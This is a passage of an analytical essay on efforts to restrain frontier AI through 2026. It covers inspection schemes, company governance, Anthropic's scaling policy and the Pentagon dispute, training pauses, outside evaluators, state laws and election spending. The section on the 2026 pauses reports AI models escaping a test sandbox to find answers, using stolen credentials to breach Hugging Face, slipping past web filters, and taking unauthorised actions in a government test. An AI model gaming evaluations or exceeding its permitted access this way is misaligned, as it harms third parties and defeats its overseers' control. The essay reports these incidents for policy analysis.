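Large data centres are hard to hide. Cottier and Bye studied them from satellite images and public documents, without going inside. The results are rough. Epoch AI's directory gives Horinger 170 megawatts for computing, while Cottier and Bye allow for up to 286 megawatts of capacity. Satellite images also cannot show what the machines are doing, so inspectors would need access to the buildings or to the chips' records. Counting chips at the factory is not enough, since restricted chips have reached China.

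Carlsmith mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as one model, and suggests that countries could build data centres that would be easy to attack if cooperation broke down. Hunt cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98 percent of countries have ratified. That level of support is encouraging for diplomacy, but the convention banned weapons that no big consumer industry was selling.

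Inspection could also make companies less careful, because teams in the race model take fewer precautions when they can see how close their rivals are. Inspectors could reduce this problem if they confirmed that a company had stopped but didn't publish how good its latest model was.

### The Paris Call

The closest thing to a joint commitment so far is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which doesn't commit anyone to stopping AI development. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

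Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States or China, which together have received about 82 percent of AI computing power since 2022. Shared warnings could still be useful, because a company that hears about a rival's accident may fix the same fault in its own models. But a signatory that delayed a model to test it properly would have no assurance that OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone else would wait.

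## What safety-minded founders, boards and staff have achieved inside AI companies

Unlike outsiders, an AI company's engineers can refuse to build a product, its directors can dismiss the chief executive, and its founders can write safety rules before it has much business to protect. Insiders have tried all three since 2018, usually when a competitor was ready to take whatever they turned down.

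### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. In spring 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. By June Google had told staff it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It also published AI principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms.

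The signatories were about 5 percent of the workforce and had no formal say over contracts. They had influence because good machine-learning engineers were scarce and could easily find other jobs. But Google gave up very little revenue. According to leaked emails, managers had hoped the work might grow to $250 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of the parent company's revenue.

The Pentagon lost little either; Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the work, and Maven grew. Google's promise lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 the company dropped the passage on weapons and surveillance, and Demis Hassabis and a colleague cited global competition over AI as the reason. A year later Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating for military work that Anthropic had refused, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The staff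 protest had worked when the contract was small and no rival seemed close.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it set up a profit-making company in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept legal control, and investors accepted a cap on their returns. The directors' duty was to the mission of making AI benefit humanity, and they could dismiss anyone. This structure gave safety-minded directors about as much formal power as seems possible.

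On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Within five days, he had returned and three of those four directors had left the board.

Staff and an investor together reversed the board's decision to remove Altman. OpenAI's employees held shares in its profits, and investors were about to buy some of those shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Then Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's offer unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman.

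An engineer who expected $2 million for her shares would have owned part of a nearly empty company if she stayed loyal to the board and most of her colleagues left. If she signed the letter, either Altman would return and the share sale would go ahead, or she would have a job at Microsoft. Each new signature made it riskier to be among the last to hold out, much as in the coordination games of Andreoni and colleagues. The directors could have kept legal control of OpenAI with few people left in it, while the same researchers carried on at Microsoft, which had no nonprofit board and already had broad rights to OpenAI's technology.

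Money doesn't explain every signature, since many employees liked Altman and the board barely explained why it had dismissed him. The case is also a poor test of safety against profit, because a law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because they were worried about product safety or the pace of development. It is much better evidence that legal control gives a board little power if the staff can leave together and a rich investor will hire them.

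### OpenAI's structure since then

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, left without signing an agreement never to criticise the company, expecting to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Few people in AI have fitted the strict definition of a committed minority so closely. OpenAI dropped the agreements after journalists reported on them. The Hill reported that in June thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, asked companies not to use such agreements to silence criticism about risk.

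In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit hold shares in the business but no longer control it. Former employees and charities objected, as did Elon Musk, a co-founder who by then ran a competitor. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the legal power to challenge the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control.

The company completed a revised restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the business and the right to appoint its directors. Microsoft received about 27 percent. The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and it no longer capped investors' returns. A Foundation committee can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe.

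The attorneys general preserved a power that the 2023 directors had been unable to use, but it is doubtful that anyone will use it now. Nearly the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and the company, so they would mostly be overruling themselves. OpenAI was also reportedly preparing to go public by September 2026, which would give staff and investors even more to lose from a fight over control.

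### Anthropic's case for competing

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020 and 2021. They expected a careful company at the frontier to influence the others, and they hoped for a "race to the top" in which developers compete to look responsible and copy one another's precautions.

Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of setting off an AI race. OpenAI started that race when it released ChatGPT in November, and ChatGPT was already widely known when Claude went on sale in March 2023. The delay may have postponed the race by a few months, and Anthropic probably lost the lead in consumer chatbots as a result. Nobody knew in 2022 how large that market would be, so it is unclear how much Anthropic's founders thought they were giving up.

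In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules that tied safety measures to what its models could do. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, the company would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy after two and a half years and claimed two successes. It said the rules had pushed its engineers to build filters that block dangerous chemical and biological content, in place since May 2025, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's publication.

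The second claim is somewhat overstated. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind published its own eight months after. The British government had also asked leading developers to publish safety policies before a summit in November 2023, so Anthropic can't take all the credit. Still, rivals copied the idea, and some copied the filters too. These measures were fairly cheap, and Anthropic itself describes the cost of its filters as reasonable.

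### The promise to pause

The original policy also included an expensive requirement that Anthropic "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

A major revision in October 2024 and smaller ones in 2025 kept that commitment, but version 3.0 removed it in February 2026. Anthropic now distinguishes between what it will do regardless of its rivals' actions and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding, and publicly grades its progress toward them. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

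Anthropic gave several reasons for no longer being bound by its own safety pauses. Its thresholds had turned out to be vague. By 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were out before the studies finished. Governments had not stepped in as Anthropic had hoped. One company could not meet the hardest requirements alone. RAND, a research organisation, considers the highest level of protection against theft, which would stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic was blunter with the press and cited "heightened competition", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

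People disagree about whether this broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had mentioned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make them. But the post also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In the LessWrong comments on the post, one reader recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some had stopped believing any company's safety commitments.

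Both accounts can be true, because the text allowed revision and employees evidently described it as binding. A company that can rewrite its own rule will keep it while doing so is bearable, and outsiders learn little about its commitment until the rule becomes harder to keep. Anthropic never announced a pause under the old clause, so it dropped the promise before anyone saw it tested.

Version 3.0 retains a narrower commitment in an appendix on competitors, under which Anthropic would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. When the nearest rival is days or weeks behind, executives can honestly disagree about whether their company is leading. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was out by July 2026, still had such an appendix.

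### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders also tried to protect the company from its shareholders. They designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. The number they choose was meant to rise in stages to a majority of the board. Anthropic says the group also advises the board on reducing the risks of advanced AI.

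Anthropic disclosed a weakness in its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023: a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has never announced a case in which the trustees overruled management on safety, so there is no record for judging how they would behave in a crisis.

Before the November 2026 share offering, some people expected the Trust to put investors off. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* suggested that the company's governance could delay the sale and lower the price. The sale was still the largest on record. Investors may have accepted that the trustees might one day cost them money, but it seems at least as likely that they thought this would never happen.

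The new investors bought only about 5 percent of the company, and founders, staff and earlier investors kept most of the rest, so the offering did not by itself put the new investors in charge. But it made any use of the Trust's power much more expensive. If the trustees wanted new directors who would cancel a dangerous model, the share price would fall within minutes, and every employee who owned shares would see the cost. OpenAI's directors were in a similar position when they lost in 2023. Anthropic's staff may care more about safety than OpenAI's did then, and this could matter more than anything in the Trust's documents.

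### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's clearest stand against a powerful customer was over military use of its models. In 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and refused to sign when the government rejected any restrictions. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which cut it off from military work.

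OpenAI took the business within hours. It said its own agreement ruled out the same uses, but critics doubted this because the contract allowed all lawful uses. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, a sensible attempt to stop one company from undercutting another, but it failed within days. They argued that officials were playing the companies off against each other, which would work only while nobody knew where the others stood.

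In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one of the two designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

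Anthropic's refusal had lasted about nine months by then and had hurt the company, though the harm is hard to measure because the publicity also helped. Claude reached the top of Apple's American app chart the day after the Pentagon's deadline, and the sanctions did not prevent the share offering. The military still got advanced AI. Anthropic controlled only its own product, and even that control counted against it in court. British abolitionists eventually got the state to enforce restraint on merchants, whereas in this case the state punished a company for showing restraint.

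### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test while looking for the answers to it. They found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Separately, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed.

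OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused some of its work. It first stopped research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or reach the internet, then resumed them with restrictions. On 7 August it concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have hacking abilities rated "critical", the highest level in its safety rules. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run and many experiments with Astra stayed on hold longer. Smaller training runs and sales of existing models continued.

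The new safeguards failed on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) links the pause directly to the failure of the first upgrades. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, states that the second pause ended on 1 October. Training had resumed without live internet access, and a central system could now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

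*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security work as well. It had deleted its promise to pause five months earlier.

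These sacrifices were real but small. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said OpenAI's pause might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. Monitoring is also a lasting burden, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. But the two pauses together lasted less than a month, and OpenAI was still level with the leaders in late October. The two companies had no agreement but slowed down at about the same time, so neither lost much ground to the other.

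It is also hard to say how far committed insiders were responsible for the pauses. A company whose software breaks into other companies has ordinary reasons to stop, including lawsuits and frightened customers. After such an incident, safety researchers also had less persuading to do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

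### Twelve hundred signatures

The Hugging Face breach also prompted the largest public statement by AI staff so far. On 28 July, employees of the main developers published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to build the means to slow AI development. A list of signatories saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total soon passed 1,200. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed.

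The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of them and said they wanted the option to pause later, not a pause now. They feared that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals.

Unlike the Maven letter, which set staff against management, this one had management's support. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Most people therefore risked nothing by signing, which makes it weak evidence of commitment, although 267 people signed anonymously even with their bosses' names on the list. The letter could still be useful, because companies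 that want a binding rule but won't move first need somewhere to say so. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz, usually a severe critic of the industry, called it the most important open letter in years.

Two months later, at the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, which gave some employees a reason to be nervous. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. He says managers told him, without putting it in writing, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email, which it had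 once given her access to for work.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It says the three employees it fired each broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It has not published details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The three warned that colleagues were now afraid to speak, and whoever is right, a few such dismissals are enough to make safety staff more careful about what they tell outsiders. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR, but that did not happen.

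### Letting evaluators in

Outside evaluators have gained a good deal of access in a short time. In a comment on an older forum post, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, someone from SecureBio, which works on biological risks, wrote that the group would like to test models before release but depended on each company's goodwill. By October 2026 SecureBio was one of Anthropic's evaluators, as Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the access that its own risk staff have, with company laptops and desks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require them to remove some kinds of information, but METR may disclose the removal and say whether it agrees with it.

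In mid-November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups. The groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's findings matter more than the announcements. In October, it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July 2026, posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. METR wrote the review under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto it,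 but Anthropic did not block the criticism.

If METR is right, people were safe in July mainly because of something other than the safety staff's work, and that protection was disappearing. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the question that matters most.

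METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, though it based this on the models it expected to build rather than those it had. It released Claude Fable 5.2 between the review and this statement, and sold its shares nine days after that. METR may have influenced what Anthropic admitted, but it did not visibly delay the release or the share sale.

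SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR could never be one. It has too few people, some of them have close social ties to AI company staff, and Anthropic can withdraw their access at any time. Anthropic compares the arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place inside big banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners, and they have a regulator's backing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that auditors have no standard to check a company against, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might undermine human control. She would rather see the evidence made public. On that view, the November redactions did more harm than a shortage of auditors would.

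### Restraint or respectability

The cases look like this side by side:

| Case | Who acted, with what power | What they gave up | Who took the business | Did it last? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Claude, 2022 | Founders, who ran the company | Probably the lead in chatbots | OpenAI | Until March 2023 |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Staff who were hard to replace | A small contract | Palantir and others | The weapons promise, until 2025 |
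| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Directors with legal control | Their seats, for three of the four | Microsoft was ready to | Five days |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Founders | Nothing known | Nobody | Until February 2026 |
| Pentagon terms, 2026 | Anthropic's leaders, by refusing to sign | Military work | OpenAI | Yes, as of November 2026 |
| Training pauses, 2026 | Managers at OpenAI and Anthropic | A few weeks of some training | Nobody visibly | Training resumed; new controls stayed |

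Nobody in the table gave up a place at the frontier for more than a few months. Apart from the Maven promise, the restraint that has lasted longest without a retreat limits how customers may use a model. Insiders have won delays and restrictions but have not ended any line of development that their company badly wanted.

People who defend working inside AI companies would say it has achieved roughly what they promised. Several rivals have copied Anthropic's filters, and evaluators now work in offices that used to be closed to them. Defenders would also argue that if the founders had stayed out, someone else would have taken their place and might have refused to let the evaluators in.

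Critics reply that Anthropic also added a strong competitor. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues illustrates how much that could matter. With µ at 1 and hostility at 0.5, four equal teams that know nothing about one another's capability each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. A fifth team lowers everyone's safety to 0.4 and raises the risk to 60 percent. To cancel that increase, the newcomer would have to reduce hostility among the teams to 0.4, perhaps by getting them to share safety methods or trust one another's intentions. Anthropic's founders were in effect betting that they could do this. Nobody can measure hostility between real companies, but the public quarrels between Anthropic and OpenAI give little reason to think it has fallen much.

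Some critics go further and compare a company's voluntary commitments with slaveholders freeing their own slaves. In Virginia, for example, slaveholders voluntarily freed thousands of people while slavery kept growing. After the state made it easier to free slaves in 1782, Robert Carter, one of its richest planters, began freeing nearly 500 people, and by 1810 about 30,000 free black people lived there. Between 1790 and 1810, however, the number of enslaved people in the state rose from about 290,000 to about 390,000.

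The comparison is unfair to Carter in one respect, because the people he freed were free whatever his neighbours did. If an AI company holds back a dangerous system and a rival builds it, everyone still faces the danger. The comparison also flatters AI companies more than critics may intend, since Carter gave up his slaves and the companies are still building frontier AI. Many people object to the whole analogy because slavery had living victims and the worst harms of AI are still forecasts. An engineer who thinks disaster is unlikely and medical progress is likely is not in a slaveholder's moral position. The analogy is stronger against insiders who say the danger is grave and keep building.

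The Quakers of Pennsylvania are a better precedent for the insiders. In 1776 their yearly meeting in Philadelphia told members to free their slaves or lose their membership. This did little to reduce slavery as a whole, but it left a group of people who had given up their own slaves and could demand that others do the same. Voluntary restraint can prepare the way for a law in this way if people give up enough to convince outsiders that they are sincere. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms probably meets that standard better than anything in its scaling policy.

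How one judges Anthropic depends partly on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company looks very good if the kind of careful work it already does can solve the problem. If the problem is much harder, he thinks things look grim for everyone and a more careful competitor is not enough.

Insiders can also be useful after they leave. Stamatov found that no British slave merchant joined the abolitionists, but John Newton, who had once commanded slave ships, told Parliament what he had seen. He gave this evidence more than thirty years after leaving the trade, whereas people who leave AI companies can speak while their knowledge is fresh. NPR reports that an Anthropic researcher who resigned, partly over the Hugging Face breach, drew lawmakers' attention with warnings during the same summer's debate. But staff who own shares and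 hope to work in the industry again have strong reasons not to do the same.

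## Elections, laws and public opinion on AI

By 1833, British abolitionists had enough voters behind them to unseat members of Parliament. At the end of 2026, AI safety advocates in the United States had plenty of money, and the public distrusted the AI industry, but they had no comparable bloc of voters. They have won two important state laws, both much weaker than the bills they grew out of. Many of their preferred candidates won in November 2026, though it is hard to know how much the advocates contributed to those wins.

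### California's vetoed bill and its successor

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down completely and hire outside auditors every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

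OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. They argued that it would drive developers out of California and make developers of open-weight models liable for what other people did with them. Wiener made concessions that August, dropping a proposed state agency, criminal penalties for false statements and most of the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster had happened. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, when a small model used for a sensitive task could be just as dangerous.

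Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The law does not require audits or a shutdown capability, and it does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI and Meta pressed for federal rules instead.

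Most of the companies were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 required little new from them. Its main effect is to make it easier to see when a company weakens its commitments. A developer can still rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but it must now publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, or about $1 million every 16 minutes.

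### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill, co-written by Assemblymember Alex Bores, barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. After heavy lobbying by the industry, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and created an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

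In both states, the companies accepted disclosure requirements but got rid of the clause that could have stopped them from selling a product, which was the part of each bill most likely to override a commercial incentive.

### Federal preemption

Much of the AI industry wants preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws, more than any other policy. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had tried to negotiate a shorter freeze with exceptions for children's safety and for musicians whose voices AI could copy. She decided the exceptions were too weak and led the effort to remove the freeze. The AI industry's most lopsided defeat in Congress therefore owed more to parents and the music industry than to fear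 that AI could cause human extinction.

Supporters of preemption tried again later that year to pass it in a defence bill, but failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot repeal them.

In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed freezing state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for new federal audits. Their 269-page draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it too. A safety group also thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll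 Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

In July Obernolte and Trahan returned with the FRONTIER Act. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements increasing with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). National standards would again replace a patchwork of state ones. By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

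Federal preemption of state AI laws could help or harm safety, depending on what the federal law requires. A federal law that required real audits would bind every American developer at once, much as the Act of 1807 bound every British slave merchant. A weak federal law would be worse than none, because it would cancel the laws California and New York already have. The argument in Congress is largely about how much regulation the industry must accept in return for a single set of national rules.

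### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more drastic bill in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Critics object that the list would ban some current products.

The bill has not become law, and it will lapse in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it in the new Congress. The sponsors have made no formal concessions, but in November Casar named a narrower aim, banning AI that builds better AI, as a priority. Hashim and colleagues report that before the election he said a Democratic House would summon the heads of AI companies. Even a bill with no chance of passing can make mandatory audits look moderate, though nobody has shown that this one did.

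### Super PACs

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. It must name its donors, but a donor may be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret.

In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry showed how useful one could be. Its super PAC, Fairshake, built up a huge fund, attacked candidates who wanted tighter rules and rewarded friends in both parties. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes how AI investors copied the model in August 2025 with Leading the Future. A rival network, Public First, followed a few months later. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, identifies their backers and the separate arms that each uses for Democrats and Republicans:

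| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Light regulation and one national law | Binding rules for frontier developers |
| Main donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to a linked nonprofit; Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
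| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry. Guardrails Alliance's funders include tech workers and teachers' unions, and a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together. Gage calls the groups populist because they object more to who controls AI than to the technology.

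Leading the Future helped to create its own opposition. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community (people who try to do the most good with their time and money), started donating after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He said in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) that he did not want politicians to stay silent for fear of a rich and ruthless group.

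### How much they spent

Published totals range from under $50 million to $250 million because they count different things:

| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $48 million | Spending by safety groups and individual donors, as of mid-October | Curi |
| $50.7 million | The two big networks' spending in primaries | Sledge |
| $72.3 million | Spending that AI-focused super PACs had reported to the federal regulator by 6 November | Gage |
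| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle | Stan |
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

The $79 million figure in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) comes from a tracker that the writer Molly White runs, so it is no surprise that it agrees with her larger total of $250 million. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counts about $170 million of that total as cryptocurrency money, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI.

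Gage divides the $72.3 million into $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from safety and populist groups. Mancur Olson's theory of small, rich interests would suggest that the industry's side should have the larger share. Its share was smaller partly because Leading the Future chose to keep more than $20 million for later. Commitment also played a part, since some AI researchers gave their own money to the safety side, but an AI company backed that side too.

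Anthropic's support makes it hard to treat the campaign as a contest between morality and commerce. The company stipulated that its gifts could not pay for electioneering, and *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its contribution as restricted to policy education. This restriction has limited effect, because a dollar for education can free another donor's dollar for campaigning. Anthropic could also profit from rules it already follows but its rivals do not, as DuPont did from limits on CFCs. Leading the Future's backers say regulation mainly protects established companies.

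However, Anthropic's politics have made it enemies in government, and Curi reports that Trump's allies began attacking the company on new grounds in September. Anthropic would give better evidence of its motives by supporting a rule that hurt it more than its competitors, such as a cap on training that the leading developer would reach first.

OpenAI was divided too. Brockman cancelled a planned second donation to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. The $25 million donation would have equalled about a quarter of the network's original fund. The employees did not have to give up their jobs or shares to influence the decision, and no competitor was in a position to profit from the cancellation.

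### Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future wanted to make an example of Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act. Stan reports that it spent more than $8.1 million against him and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using campaign finance records, puts the two networks' combined spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

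Safety advocates had a clear favourite and nearly twice as much money, but still lost. This shows at least that money could not guarantee them a seat, even in a district full of sympathetic voters. But Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, so Leading the Future spent its $8.1 million to replace one supporter of regulation with another. If the spending was meant to frighten legislators elsewhere, it may have worked briefly. By October, though, Sam Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

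### The results in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Gage reports that they took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. These are the AI groups' results in the main races she discusses:

| Group | What it did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
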